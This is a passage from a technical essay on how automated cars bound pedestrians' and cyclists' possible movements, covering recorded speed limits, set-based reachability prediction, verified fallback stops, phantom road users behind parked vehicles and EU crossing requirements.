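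For people beside the car, the method gave bounds that are far too low. Across 4,416 cases, the highest sideways speed of a pedestrian was 0.22 m/s. Someone moving at that speed would need almost 14 seconds to cross a three-metre gap, so the car would hardly ever have to slow down. Certad and colleagues counted a pedestrian as beside the car only if the two paths were not expected to meet, and put people who walked out in front of it in the crossing group. A planner that applied 0.22 m/s to everyone on the pavement would be assuming that nobody steps out, but it has to guard against someone doing so.

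A different problem is that the cyclists' maximum sideways speed beside a car came out as zero, although the same riders strayed up to 66 cm sideways. Both figures can be true only if they refer to different directions, for example if the speed is measured relative to the bicycle and the straying relative to the lane. An engineer who used the zero in a planner would be assuming that cyclists never drift towards a car.

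### The fastest person in a sample

Even if the recordings are free of errors and every case is in the right group, someone may later exceed the highest recorded speed. If people's speeds come from one population in random order, the next person has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being faster than everyone in a sample of n, because each of the n + 1 people is equally likely to be the fastest.

The Aachen recordings contain only three cases of a car driving behind a pedestrian, so the next such pedestrian has a one in four chance of slowing down more sharply than the bound allows, and Certad and colleagues warn that this value may not be representative. For the 1,464 crossings, the chance that the next pedestrian is faster than the bound is 1 in 1,465. At that rate, a fleet that meets 100,000 crossing pedestrians a day would meet about 68 who exceed it.

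The true figure is probably higher. The script can count the same pedestrian once for each car nearby, so 1,464 cases represent fewer than 1,464 people. The recordings were also made on a university campus on a weekday, so they show mostly young adults and few children, and they miss children running home from primary school. Longer recordings at the same place would not correct this. The old hand-speed constant for stamping presses had the same weakness.

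Collecting enough data is a large job even under ideal conditions. To be 95% confident that fewer than one crossing in a million exceeds the highest speed in the sample, engineers would need about three million independent crossings. At the rate in Aachen, recording that many would take about eight months, day and night.

A recorded maximum can also be too high. The drone took 25 frames a second, so a position error of 4 cm between two frames adds 1 m/s to the measured speed unless the software smooths it out. The maximum is the statistic most exposed to such errors because a single bad track can set it.

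Engineers can keep one bad track from having much effect by choosing a high percentile, such as the speed that 99.9% of people stay below. But the bound then has a known failure rate of one person in a thousand, so the guarantee becomes a probability, which worst-case planning was supposed to avoid. Only a physical limit such as 12.4 m/s avoids this problem, but cars can't drive if they assume people move that fast. In practice, engineers must choose among bounds that some people will exceed, and recordings are most useful for estimating how many.

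### Different bounds for different streets

If the car assumes the same maximum speed for road users on every street, that speed has to be high enough for children leaving school at the end of the day. The car will then drive very slowly past a lone adult on an arterial road at midnight. The obvious remedy is to vary the assumed maximum, using perhaps 4.0 m/s outside a school and 1.8 m/s on the arterial road.

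Recorded data can support such a division. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) groups recorded pedestrian tracks by behaviour before calculating where a person could go next. On a set of real tracks, this gave less conservative predictions than treating all pedestrians alike. For example, if people walking steadily had their own group, joggers would no longer raise that group's bound. But the guarantee then also depends on putting each person in the right group.

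However, a child can run just as fast beside an arterial road as outside a school. The two places differ in how many children are there and how likely one of them is to run out. Assuming a lower maximum speed for the arterial road is therefore a judgement about probability, although it is expressed as a speed. Koopman and colleagues warn against this, writing that setting "worst" cases that are only probably true "simply buries the problem".

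Their own solution is to make the probability explicit. The narrow sets of driving conditions that they proposed for slippery roads can also reflect how likely a child is to run out from a row of parked cars. If automated cars treated every parked car as certain to hide a child, traffic would be gridlocked day and night. The car therefore chooses a set of conditions based on a prior belief about the risk, which is low in the middle of the night and medium when children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the street, the estimated risk becomes high and the car slows to a very low speed. The car would also drive more cautiously when a football crowd is leaving a stadium.

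The car may choose the wrong set of conditions. Suppose it assumes a maximum speed of 1.8 m/s because it has not detected a playground behind a hedge, and a child three metres from its path runs out at 10 km/h. The car has assumed that nobody could reach its path in less than 1.67 seconds, but the child does so in 1.08. If the car was driving at the highest speed its bound allowed, it is still travelling at about 14 km/h when the child gets there. The calculation was correct and the proof remains valid for the conditions it assumed, but those conditions didn't apply to this street.

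Assuming too high a maximum speed is a much less serious mistake than assuming one that is too low. A car that expects children where there are none loses a few seconds. This is a strong reason to use the high bound by default and lower it only on good evidence. Koopman and colleagues suggest introducing automated cars in roughly this way. The cars might at first stay below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, and engineers would then allow higher speeds in particular conditions as they validated them.

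Koopman and colleagues consider separate sets useful only if the car can observe the difference between them or estimate it with little uncertainty. A thermometer can show that a road is too warm for ice, but establishing that no child is within running distance is much harder. A ball in the road can warn of a nearby child, but only if the car arrives in time to detect it. Maps can mark schools and their hours but don't show a Saturday fair in the playground. The researchers would let map data influence the car's estimate without treating it as fact.

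German law makes a similar distinction based on the person. Graubohm and colleagues explain that drivers there may trust adult pedestrians on the pavement not to run suddenly into the road, unless they show clear signs of impaired judgement. A planner that copied this rule would have to tell children from adults at a distance, often from behind. Mistaking a short adult for a child would delay the passengers slightly, but mistaking a tall ten-year-old for an adult would apply the lower speed bound to someone who may well run.

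Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of moving between sets to future work. Whatever method is used, the proven guarantees can be no more reliable than the car's choice of set. If the car picks too permissive a set in one encounter out of ten thousand, it has no guarantee in that encounter, even if engineers chose the bound for each set carefully.

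## Tightening the bound for a person the car can see

A speed bound alone is the same for a person walking away from the road as for one walking towards it. If both are three metres from the car's path and the bound is 2.0 m/s, the planner assumes that either could be in front of the car in 1.5 seconds. But people need time to speed up and turn round, and a car that can see a person can measure which way they are moving and how fast. Koschi and colleagues used these measurements to shrink the pedestrian's reachable set in two ways. They applied physical limits on how quickly a person can change speed or direction. They also left out the parts of the street where traffic rules forbid people to walk, which relies on people obeying the law.

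### Building the reachable set

The calculation starts from the person's measured position, speed and direction, all of which contain errors. Koschi and colleagues replace the measured position with a disc whose radius is the largest position error they expect, and widen the speed and direction into ranges. For example, a person measured at 1.4 m/s might be walking at anything from 1.2 to 1.6 m/s, and somewhat to the left or right of the measured direction.

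The software then works out two sets for each future moment. The first uses only the acceleration limit, a. At a constant velocity, the person would be somewhere inside the starting disc shifted by one of the possible velocities multiplied by the elapsed time, t. Speeding up, slowing down or turning can move them no more than at²/2 away from that position, so the software widens the shifted area by that distance in every direction. With a limit of 0.6 m/s², this adds 30 cm after one second and 1.2 m after two.

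The acceleration-limited set eventually grows too fast, because a person who keeps accelerating will exceed any speed bound. The second set corrects for this by growing outwards at the speed bound V once the person could have reached it, which takes at least (V − v)/a seconds from speed v. The person must be inside both sets, so the software keeps only the area where the sets overlap. It also allows 35 cm around the person's centre for their body.

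Suppose three people are each three metres from the car's path, with a speed bound of 2.0 m/s and an acceleration limit of 2.0 m/s². Ignoring measurement errors, a person walking towards the road at 1.4 m/s could reach the path in 1.5 seconds, a person standing still in 2.0 seconds, and a person walking away at 1.4 m/s in 2.6 seconds. The automated car from the earlier examples responds in half a second and brakes at 6.86 m/s², so under the arrival-time rule it could pass them at 26, 37 and 51 km/h respectively. Under the speed bound alone, it could pass all three at 25 km/h.

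The person walking away would actually need 2.9 seconds if they kept to both limits. The overlap gives a shorter time because it can include places the person could not reach while keeping to both limits. Using the overlap makes the calculation quick, and the error is on the safe side.

Koschi and colleagues also calculate the sets for short intervals instead of single instants. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m in 0.1 seconds, so a planner that checked only once every 0.1 seconds could miss a collision between checks. Predicting one pedestrian two seconds ahead took 23 milliseconds with intervals of 0.1 seconds and 5 milliseconds with intervals of 0.5 seconds.

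### Traffic rules as part of the prediction

The set still covers part of the road. Koschi and colleagues reduce it further with rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. By default, they assume that a pedestrian stays on the pavement or uses a crossing where the pedestrian has priority. For the person at the kerb, this assumption matters more than any limit on how people move. Unless that person has priority on a crossing in front of them, their set ends at the kerb, and the car can pass at 50 km/h.

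People often break these rules, so the software drops an assumption when someone violates it or can no longer avoid doing so. It then adds to the set the part of the road that the assumption had excluded.

| Assumption | When the software drops it | What it adds to the set |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody walks along the road | The person is partly on the road | A strip 1 m wide along the edge |
| Nobody steps into the road | The person can no longer stop in time | A disc the size of their stopping distance |
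| Nobody crosses away from a crossing | They cannot stop within that disc, or are already too far into the road | A corridor 2 m wide, straight across |
| Nobody crosses without priority | They are on a crossing without priority, or are crossing elsewhere | All crossings, whatever the lights show |

The software never drops the limits on speed and acceleration, but it raises them when it measures a higher value. If a pedestrian is moving faster than 2.0 m/s, the new limit is their measured speed plus the possible error and 0.1 m/s. The extra margin for acceleration is 0.05 m/s².

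In one example, a pedestrian has just stepped onto the road at 1.40 m/s. The software adds the strip along the edge and the stopping disc, but the set doesn't reach the far side because the software still assumes that the person will stop. It adds the corridor across the road only half a second later, when the pedestrian has taken another step and is moving at 1.58 m/s. A car at 50 km/h travels 6.9 m in that time.

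The acceleration limit also affects when the software drops the assumption that the person will stay out of the road, and a higher limit makes this prediction less cautious. A person walking towards the kerb at 1.35 m/s needs 1.5 m to stop at 0.6 m/s², but only 30 cm at 3 m/s². If engineers raise the limit to account for people who start quickly, the software will also wait until a person is almost in the road before dropping that assumption. A safer design would use a high limit for starting and a separate, low one for deciding whether someone can still stop.

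*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021), a doctoral thesis that reprints later work with several co-authors, defends the use of traffic rules. If a planner allowed for everything physically possible, a car could not even pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, because the other driver might swerve across. Koschi therefore aims for legal safety, meaning that the car avoids every collision that could result from other people's lawful behaviour.

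This argument works well for oncoming cars, because slowing down gives little protection against a driver who swerves at the last moment. It is weaker for pedestrians, because people step out between crossings every day and a car that has slowed down can usually stop for them. Legal safety determines who is to blame for a collision, as Mobileye's rules did for the pedestrian at a red light, but it does not make the person's injuries less severe.

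The method allows engineers to drop the rules in advance. Koschi and colleagues suggest doing this when other software has recognised a child playing at the side of the road. In the version Koschi later used for road traffic, anyone walking towards the road may cross it, so the software no longer waits for a second step. This exception doesn't cover a person standing at the kerb until they start to move.

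Rules also depend on good maps. In 31% of its predictions for cyclists during test drives on public roads, the software had to drop the assumption that they stay on the mapped lanes. Koschi attributes most violations of the assumptions to large measurement errors or gaps in the car's model of its surroundings, such as a missing cycle lane.

### How quickly a standing person can start

Suppose the engineers have dropped the rules for the person at the kerb, so that only the physical limits apply. If the person reaches the speed bound before they reach the car's path, the arrival time becomes:

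T = d/V + V/2a

The first term is the arrival time from the speed bound alone, and the second is the time the person loses while speeding up. Every tenth of a second they lose raises the car's safe speed by about 2.5 km/h. The table applies this to a person standing three metres from the car's path, with a speed bound of 2.0 m/s. In the first row, the person gets to the car's path before reaching the speed bound, so the time comes from d = aT²/2 instead.

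| Acceleration limit | Distance in the first second | Arrival time | Safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s² | 0.3 m | 3.2 s | 66 km/h |
| 1.0 m/s² | 0.5 m | 2.5 s | 49 km/h |
| 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m | 2.0 s | 37 km/h |
| 3.0 m/s² | 1.3 m | 1.8 s | 33 km/h |
| No limit | 2.0 m | 1.5 s | 25 km/h |

With an acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s², the car would not need to slow down for this person on an ordinary city street. If the person stands only one metre from the car's path, the car must stop under the plain speed bound, but it can drive at up to 33 km/h with a limit of 0.6 m/s² and up to 12 km/h with a limit of 2.0 m/s².

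Koschi and colleagues used 0.6 m/s² as their default. The value comes from Liu and colleagues, who calculated accelerations from a video of people walking along a street in Zurich and filtered the results. Filtering removes noise but also flattens short bursts of acceleration, such as when someone steps off a kerb.

The value is too low for someone who starts from rest. It implies that the person's body moves only 30 cm in the first second, which is less than half a normal step, and that they need 2.3 seconds to reach a walking speed of 1.4 m/s. It is also too low for turning. A person walking along the pavement at 1.4 m/s would need 3.7 seconds to turn towards the road without slowing down.

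Koschi later raised the default to 1.0 m/s², and used 2.0 m/s² for tests in a car park. Measurements from the test drives often exceeded even the higher default. In 6.9% of 15,650 predictions for pedestrians, the software had to raise the acceleration limit, to an average of 2.18 m/s² and at most 7.41 m/s², including a safety margin of 0.5 m/s². In 5.8% of predictions, it had to raise the speed bound from 2.0 m/s to an average of 3.39 m/s.

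Koschi considers the original limits reasonable because the average raised values were only slightly higher. This is true of the acceleration limit for motor vehicles, which rose from 8.0 to 9.5 m/s², but the average raised value for pedestrians was more than double the original. Some of the excess must be measurement error, and engineers cannot use these figures to choose a better limit without knowing how much. The highest pedestrian acceleration in the Aachen recordings may also be partly measurement error.

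Experiments in which people start from rest on a signal would be better evidence. Koschi and colleagues mention that engineers could take values from Tiemann's 2012 experiments on walking, running and stopping, but they kept the value from the video. Until engineers check a limit against such data, 2.0 m/s² is easier to defend than 0.6 or 1.0, because it at least allows a person to take a full step in the first second.

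With a limit of 2.0 m/s², the stretch of road in which a car at 50 km/h can neither stop for this person nor get past first still shrinks from more than 9 m to about 1 m, even if the person could walk diagonally towards the car.

But the car gets this benefit only if it measures the person's speed accurately. When Koschi and colleagues tested their model on recordings from a moving vehicle, they allowed for position errors of 19 to 96 cm and speed errors of 0.21 to 1.5 m/s. If the car has to assume that a person who seems to be standing still might already be moving towards the road, the smallest errors lower its safe speed from 37 to 32 km/h. The largest lower it to 14 km/h, only 1 km/h more than the plain speed bound allows with the same position error. In 2017, Liu and colleagues named velocity measurement as the main weakness of the available tracking software.

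### Two tests on the same street

A conformance test checks whether recorded people stayed inside the sets that the model predicted for them. Liu et al. and Koschi et al. both used the Zurich recordings, with the same starting limits of 2.0 m/s and 0.6 m/s², but got different results.

Liu and colleagues tested 420 people in 20,084 cases, each covering 1.6 seconds. The people stayed inside their sets in 19,843 cases, or 98.8%. In 229 of the other 241 cases, the person moved faster than 2.0 m/s, and in the remaining 12, the person changed direction too quickly. Koschi and colleagues tested 389 people and reported that all of them stayed inside their sets.

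The main reason is probably the adjustable speed bound. Liu and colleagues kept the bound at 2.0 m/s, so anyone who jogged past the camera would fail the test. The other model raises the bound as soon as it measures a higher speed, so a person jogging steadily at 2.5 m/s gets a bound of at least 2.6 m/s and passes.

Larger error margins also help keep a person inside the predicted set. Liu and colleagues allowed for errors of 10 cm in position and 0.1 m/s in velocity. Koschi and colleagues allowed for 15 to 30 cm, 0.15 m/s, and 0.2 to 0.5 radians (11 to 29 degrees) in walking direction. For a person walking at 1.4 m/s, a direction error of 29 degrees shifts the predicted position sideways by 67 cm after one second, while the acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s² contributes only 30 cm. Someone who turned much faster than the limit allows could therefore still have stayed inside the set.

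The groups of people may have differed too. Koschi and colleagues say their test covers people who only walk, so they may have left out some of the runners among the 420.

Full coverage is therefore better evidence for the combination of limits and margins than for the 0.6 m/s² limit itself. In the stricter test, only 12 of 20,084 cases failed because of a sudden change of direction, but this isn't independent support for the limit, because Liu and colleagues had taken it from the same video. They also counted every moment of every person's walk equally, about 48 cases per person. Someone who steps off a kerb does so once, so a model could get that moment wrong for many people and still pass 99% of the cases.

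The adjustable bound has a similar weakness. It covers people who are already moving fast when the prediction starts, but not people who stand still and then run. Suppose a child standing three metres from the car's path accelerates at 3 m/s² to 10 km/h. The child reaches the path after 1.5 seconds, but with limits of 2.0 m/s and 2.0 m/s², the software predicts 2.0 seconds. A car passing at its permitted 37 km/h is still moving at 11 km/h when the child gets there. The software raises both limits once it measures the child's movement, but by then the car is already braking as hard as it can.

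Liu and colleagues say their model suits places where people can be expected to walk and to turn slowly, such as a production plant. For other places, they suggest either higher limits or switching to a more cautious model when someone behaves unusually. Higher limits account for the child from the first moment, but switching happens too late unless the child gives some warning.

### Learning the sets from recordings

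Engineers can also derive the sets from recorded tracks, without choosing an acceleration limit. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* does this with drone recordings from a large junction in Tianjin, China. The method cuts the tracks into short pieces and labels each with a behaviour, such as crossing to the left, crossing illegally or not crossing. To predict a new person's movement, it selects pieces that have the same label, start close to the person and head within 45 degrees of the person's direction. The range of velocities in those pieces determines how the set grows.

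The resulting sets are much smaller. For a person on a corner about to cross to the right, the average set was less than a quarter the size of a baseline set that ignored behaviour and direction. A car whose route did not cross that part of the junction could have driven on without slowing.

However, the smaller sets missed the person's true position more often. For predictions more than three seconds ahead, they contained it about 91% of the time, so a planner that relied on them would be wrong about where roughly one person in eleven could be. The baseline sets levelled off at about 98% for predictions more than six seconds ahead.

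The researchers also prove that their sets contain every position the person can reach, provided that the software has identified the person's behaviour correctly, all the labels are right, and the recordings include the most extreme velocities for that behaviour. These conditions did not all hold in the experiment, given the 91% result. The experiment used a simple labelling method based on position and direction, and the researchers expect better labels to improve the result considerably.

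The method is a poor fit for the person at the kerb for two reasons. First, the researchers removed all data with speeds below 0.5 m/s before the analysis, including people standing almost still beside the crossings. Second, illegal crossings were hard to predict. In one scenario, the size of the set for illegal crossings varied so much between runs that its standard deviation was three times its average, probably because the selected tracks were too few or too different from one another. A planner could combine the sets for all behaviours to avoid relying on a prediction of which one applies, but this would lose much of the reduction in size.

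### Checking a full stop before every move

A reachable set protects the person only if the car always has a way to stay out of it. Liu and colleagues ensure this for their robot with a safety check that runs between the ordinary planner and the motors. At every planning step, it works as follows:

1. The planner proposes a motion for the next short step.
2. The safety software adds a full stop to the end of it.
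3. It calculates everywhere the robot and each person could be until the robot is at rest.
4. If the robot's set never overlaps with a person's, the robot carries out the proposed step and stores the stop as its fallback braking manoeuvre.
5. If they do overlap, the robot rejects the proposal and carries out the last stop that it stored.

The stored stop is still safe one step later, because the earlier check covered everything each person could do until the robot came to rest. The robot begins at a standstill, which is safe under passive safety. At every later step it has either a new stop that passed the check or the rest of an old one, so it always has a safe option. If a new proposal passes the check while the robot is braking, the robot drives on instead of completing the stop.

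This arrangement allows engineers to use a planner that they can't verify, including one based on machine learning.

In November 2018, Koschi and a co-author tested the check on a BMW in a car park. The car followed a fixed path at 2.0 m/s (7 km/h), and the planner that proposed its motions had no information about pedestrians. When a person blocked the path, no new proposal passed the check, so the car carried out its last verified stop. A few seconds later the person walked away, a new proposal passed, and the car drove on.

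For roads, the thesis also requires the fallback to end where the car may safely stand, for example outside the junction it is approaching. This addresses the objection that passive safety would let a vehicle stop on a railway track. Koschi and three co-authors applied this version to recordings of real traffic. In one, a man looking at his phone walks along the pavement and then crosses the road in front of the car. The check rejected three proposals in a row, and the simulated car slowed down along its first verified fallback until the man had crossed. The result was similar with a planner that ignored all other road users, although the check had to intervene repeatedly.

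The man was jaywalking. While he was still walking along the pavement, the standard rules would have kept his set mostly off the road, but the researchers had relaxed the rules for him because he seemed inattentive. The recording shows that the fallback works once the prediction includes the crossing, but it does not show that the car would have recognised the danger by itself.

The loop also affects the response time. A person may start to move just after the sensors have measured them, and the car then continues with its proposed motion until the planned stop begins. In the road recordings, each step lasted 0.6 seconds and the calculation took 0.18 seconds on average. So at least 0.78 seconds can pass before the car brakes, instead of the half-second in the earlier examples. For the person standing three metres away, with both limits at 2.0, the longer delay lowers the safe speed from 37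 to 30 km/h. Shorter steps would recover some of that speed.

### When the fallback no longer works

The argument for the stored stop depends on people staying inside the sets the software used to check it. If someone breaks a traffic rule, the software drops the rule and their set suddenly grows. The stored stop may then enter the added area.

In the red-light example from Koschi and colleagues, the software dropped its assumption that the pedestrian would respect the light once they entered the crossing. At that point, the car could brake in time from 12.5 m/s but not from 13.8 m/s. Braking hard at 8 m/s², it needs about 2 m less to stop from the lower speed. Koschi and colleagues propose calculating escape manoeuvres for several speeds at once, so that the car can slow down a little before it needs the extra room.

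A related method in the thesis finds the parts of a planned route where the car depends on other people's good behaviour. Koschi and three co-authors mark a point of no return, after which the car can no longer get back to safety, and a point of guaranteed arrival, after which it is safe again. Between the two, a collision may be unavoidable if someone breaks an assumption. The planner can penalise the length of this stretch to favour routes that keep it short. They demonstrated the method for overtaking, but a driver who is too close to the kerbside pedestrian to stop and too far away to get past first is in a similar position.

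The planner also has to calculate how long the car can wait before it must act. Suppose the automated car from the earlier examples is doing 50 km/h and a person is standing in its lane 28 m ahead. The car needs 21 m to stop, so it can continue for another 7 m, or half a second, before it has to react. It may have longer if it can also steer round the person. The time-to-react is the longest the car can stay on its current course and still avoid a collision by braking, steering or accelerating.

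Most methods estimate this time by trying a limited number of escape manoeuvres, so they can miss a later one that would have worked. *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, by Söntges, Koschi and Althoff, instead calculates when escape becomes impossible. The method works out everywhere the car itself could go from a given moment and removes all the places where it might collide. If nothing is left at the end of the three-second planning period, no escape exists. A search along the car's current course then finds the earliest moment from which there is no escape.

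The model car is deliberately more agile than a real one, so if it cannot escape, a real car can't either. It can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² both along the road and sideways, without first turning its wheels.

Söntges and colleagues compared the result with the latest escape a trajectory planner could find for the same model car. For a car travelling at 72 km/h on a country road with an obstacle in its lane, escape became impossible after 0.8 seconds, and the planner found its last escape at 0.7 seconds. The times were 1.1 and 1.0 seconds for a left turn at a junction, and 0.5 and 0.3 seconds at a T-junction with three other vehicles. None of the tests included pedestrians.

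The later time is useful for driver assistance systems that should intervene only when the driver can no longer avoid a crash. An automated car should act by the earlier time, because until then it has a manoeuvre that the planner has found. A real car should act even earlier, because it cannot move as freely as the model.

Both times depend on the set predicted for the other road user. If the software assumes the person at the kerb will obey the rules, their set ends at the edge of the road, and the calculation finds no collision to avoid. The time-to-react then covers the whole planning period. By the time the person steps off and the software drops that assumption, the actual time-to-react may already have run out.

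## Bounding a person the car cannot see

A planner can allow for the time a standing person needs to speed up only if the car has measured that the person is standing. The car cannot measure what is in the hidden space between two parked vehicles, which may be empty or may contain someone who is already running. A worst-case planner therefore assumes that a person is in the hidden spot nearest the car's path and is already moving towards the path at the speed bound. For someone three metres away, with a bound of 2.0 m/s, this lowers the safe speed from 37 km/h back to 25 km/h. The nearest hidden spot is often much closer than three metres, because parked vehicles stand beside the lane.

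### Driving past a parked motorhome

Graubohm and colleagues modelled a car driving past a motorhome that is too tall for the car's sensors to see over. A child could be standing just in front of the motorhome. The model places a line across the road, level with the front of the motorhome, where the child would step into the car's path. The model allows the child the shortest route to that line, even if it clips the motorhome's front corner, because many vehicles have rounded corners.

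As long as a hidden child could get in front of the car, the car must be able to stop before the line. With x for the distance from the front bumper to the line, the speed limit is:

v ≤ √(t²a² + 2ax) − ta

This is the earlier condition for stopping short of a person's line, solved for the speed. The limit falls continuously as the car approaches.

The child's assumed speed is 1.6 m/s, the factory walking speed from ISO 13855, and the car's assumed response time is 1 second. Software may need 0.4 seconds or less to classify and track a new road user, but the brakes then need time to take effect. A long response time also helps to make up for a real car's lag behind a falling speed limit. The assumed braking of 6.5 m/s² is at the lower end of what ordinary cars achieve, but neither it nor the other two values are worst cases.

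For a car 10 m from the line, the formula gives a speed of √(42.25 + 130) − 6.5 = 6.6 m/s, or 24 km/h. At that speed, the car travels 6.6 m before its brakes take effect and 3.4 m while braking, using up the 10 m available. From 50 km/h, it needs 28.7 m to stop. In the simulation, the car had to start slowing about 20 m before it drew level with the back of the motorhome.

Meanwhile, the car's view improves. The sight line past the motorhome's front corner swings round as the car approaches, so a child has to stand further back to stay hidden. On a straight road, the distance from the car's path to the nearest spot that could hide a person is:

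D = d + w(d + y)/(x + b)

Here d is the gap between the car's path and the motorhome, and w is the person's width. The sensor sits y metres in from the side of the car nearest the motorhome and b metres behind the front bumper. The table applies both formulas to a gap of 1 m, a child 30 cm wide and a car 2.1 m wide. The windscreen sensor is in the middle of the car, 1.5 m behind the bumper.

| Distance to the line | Speed limit | Nearest hidden spot, near-side front corner sensor | Far-side front corner sensor | Windscreen sensor |
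|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 39 km/h | 1.02 m | 1.05 m | 1.03 m |
| 10 m | 24 km/h | 1.03 m | 1.09 m | 1.05 m |
| 5 m | 14 km/h | 1.06 m | 1.19 m | 1.09 m |
| 2 m | 6 km/h | 1.15 m | 1.47 m | 1.18 m |
| 1 m | 3 km/h | 1.30 m | 1.93 m | 1.25 m |
| 0.5 m | 2 km/h | 1.60 m | 2.86 m | 1.31 m |

The limit applies until the car's front would cross the line before a hidden child could reach the path. A car driving exactly at the limit is always more than a second from the line, because its response alone takes a second. A child moving at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m in that time, so the limit stays in force until the nearest hidden spot is more than 1.6 m from the path. The car's view improves that much only when the car is almost at the line and barely moving.

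The researchers simulated a 1 m gap on a street with a posted limit of 50 km/h, and the calculated limit dropped below 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) for a short distance. They also simulated a narrow street with a posted limit of 30 km/h, where oncoming traffic forced a test vehicle 2.1 m wide to pass three motorhomes with 32.5 cm to spare. The calculated limit fell as low as 0.46 m/s, and the vehicle averaged 10 km/h while passing the motorhomes. The whole stretch took 29.1 seconds, compared with 16.8 seconds at a constant 30 km/h.

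With a very slow response, black ice and people sprinting out of hiding, the car took 76 seconds to cover the same stretch, and its lowest speed limit was 6.4 millimetres per second. No one would build a car that drove this slowly. The milder result matters more because it assumes a child who only walks.

That result depends heavily on the 1-second response. With the far-side sensor from the table, the car must slow to 4 km/h. The automated car from the earlier examples, with its half-second response and slightly stronger brakes, could pass at 15 km/h. But if the child runs at 10 km/h instead of walking, even that car must slow to 7 km/h. Quicker hardware helps, but a car must still slow dramatically, even without extreme assumptions.

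The braking would also be uncomfortable. A car that followed the limit exactly from 50 km/h would at first brake at 4.4 m/s², more than the 3.4 m/s² that Greibe gives as comfortable. To brake more gently, the car would have to start earlier.

Even at these speeds, the car could still hit someone. Graubohm and colleagues point out that children on bicycles or roller skates can move faster than a runner, and that a child could jump out of one of the parked vehicles. They suggest that cities wanting far fewer such collisions without very slow traffic should remove the hiding places beside the road.

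### Moving over, and looking round or under

A wider gap gives the hidden child further to go and lets the sensors see further round the motorhome, so d appears twice in the formula for the nearest hidden spot. With the researchers' values and the far-side sensor, the lowest speed rises from 4 km/h at a gap of 1 m to 17 km/h at 2 m and 43 km/h at 3 m. For a child running at 10 km/h, the speeds are 2, 4 and 11 km/h. Moving over can almost remove the delay if the planner uses a walking speed for children, but not if it uses a running speed.

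Sensor position matters most in the last two metres. A sensor on the far front corner has the best view because it sees round the motorhome at a wider angle. In the table's example, it lifts the limit 1.25 m before the line. The near-side sensor lifts it only 46 cm before the line, when the car is down to less than 2 km/h. The windscreen sensor never shows that the nearest 1.6 m is empty, so the limit falls to zero as the bumper reaches the line. Graubohm and colleagues likewise conclude that cars need wide-angle sensors at the front. For low cars with flat bonnets, they expect a roof sensor to do better, since it could see over the bonnet and rule out a hidden person much earlier.

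A low sensor might also detect a child's feet beneath a parked vehicle. Suppose the far-side corner sensor is 50 cm above the ground and the motorhome's underside is 20 cm above the ground. The highest sight line that fits under the motorhome reaches the ground 5.2 m to the side of the sensor, or 3.1 m from the car's path. If nothing else blocks the view and the sensor detects no feet, the car could rule out anyone standing closer than that. Under the researchers' other assumptions, it could then pass at about 43 km/h instead of 4 km/h. For a sensor in the middle of a roof 2 m high, the same kind of sight line reaches the ground only 23 cm beyond the motorhome's near side.

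Wheels, side skirts and kerbs would block much of the view under a vehicle. A car that detects feet there has good reason to brake, but if it detects none, it can speed up only if its sensors would certainly have picked up a small foot at that distance, including one that had just left the ground. Until engineers can show this, it is better to use looking under vehicles only to make the car more cautious.

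### Phantom pedestrians

The motorhome model deals with one vehicle and one line. On a real street, hidden areas have irregular shapes and may contain cyclists and cars as well as children. Koschi and Matthias Althoff extended the set-based method to such areas in a 2020 paper that the thesis reprints. Their software places phantoms, which are invented road users, at the edge of the car's field of view.

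The field of view is the area in which the car is certain to detect every other road user. The software finds each stretch of this area's edge that cuts across a lane, cycle path, pavement or crossing on the map. Anyone who comes into view has to pass through one of these stretches. For vehicles and cyclists, the software ignores stretches from which they could not affect the car. It adds a phantom pedestrian wherever the edge cuts across a place for walking.

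This phantom may start anywhere along its stretch of the edge, moving in any direction at any speed from zero to the speed bound. A single phantom can therefore represent everyone behind that part of the edge, including people further back, who would need longer to reach it. The software then calculates the phantom's reachable set as it would for a detected person. If the car's planned stop stays clear of this set, it also stays clear of any real person who comes out later and whose movement fits the assumptions.

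The software repeats the process in every planning cycle. As the car moves forward and detects that a space is empty, the edge of its view moves outward and the next phantom starts further away. But the phantoms depend only on the current view. If a passing van blocks the view of an empty pavement, a phantom immediately appears at the new edge, although a real person would have needed time to walk there. A planner that stored a record of the empty pavement could calculate how far someone might have come since, and would slow the car down less.

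The method also relies on the map to show where people might be. Engineers can add places such as parking areas or doors to the default pavements and crossings. This choice can matter more than the speed bound. Suppose a row of parked cars 2 m wide stands 1 m from the car's path. A phantom on the pavement behind the row is 3 m away, so at a bound of 2.0 m/s the arrival-time rule allows the earlier automated car to drive at 25 km/h. A phantom in a gap between the parked cars is only 1 m away, and the same rule keeps the car at a standstill.

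The software also assumes that people follow each traffic rule until it measures a violation, which it cannot do for a phantom pedestrian. Engineers who want protection against a child running out between parked cars therefore have to exempt hidden pedestrians in advance from the rule against stepping into the road. Otherwise the predicted phantom may stay on the pavement while a real child runs into the road.

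Engineers must also decide what to assume about hidden vehicles. In *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users*, Gassmann, Dey and colleagues (2022) placed virtual vehicles at the edges of hidden stretches of lane and checked them against Mobileye's responsibility rules. On a motorway, the dangerous hidden vehicle is a slow one just beyond a bend. They used recorded traffic to derive how slow a vehicle the car should be prepared to meet there. The speed was 87 km/h at a confidence level of 99.73%, 68 km/h at 99.99%, and only 20 km/h at 99.9999%. When sensors cannot narrow the range of possible speeds, the confidence level engineers require largely determines how fast the car may drive.

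### What regulators require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h or an unobstructed cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. ETSC had objected to these figures in the draft. If the pedestrian or cyclist comes out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle need not avoid the collision, but it must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

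A separate formula covers people who start to cross the street in front of the vehicle. At 50 km/h, the vehicle must avoid them if they enter its lane at least 1.41 seconds ahead of it. But this applies only if they were visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the lane, which is how long a person walking at 5 km/h takes to cover 1 m. A child who appears from behind a van less than 1 m from the lane can fall outside the requirement.

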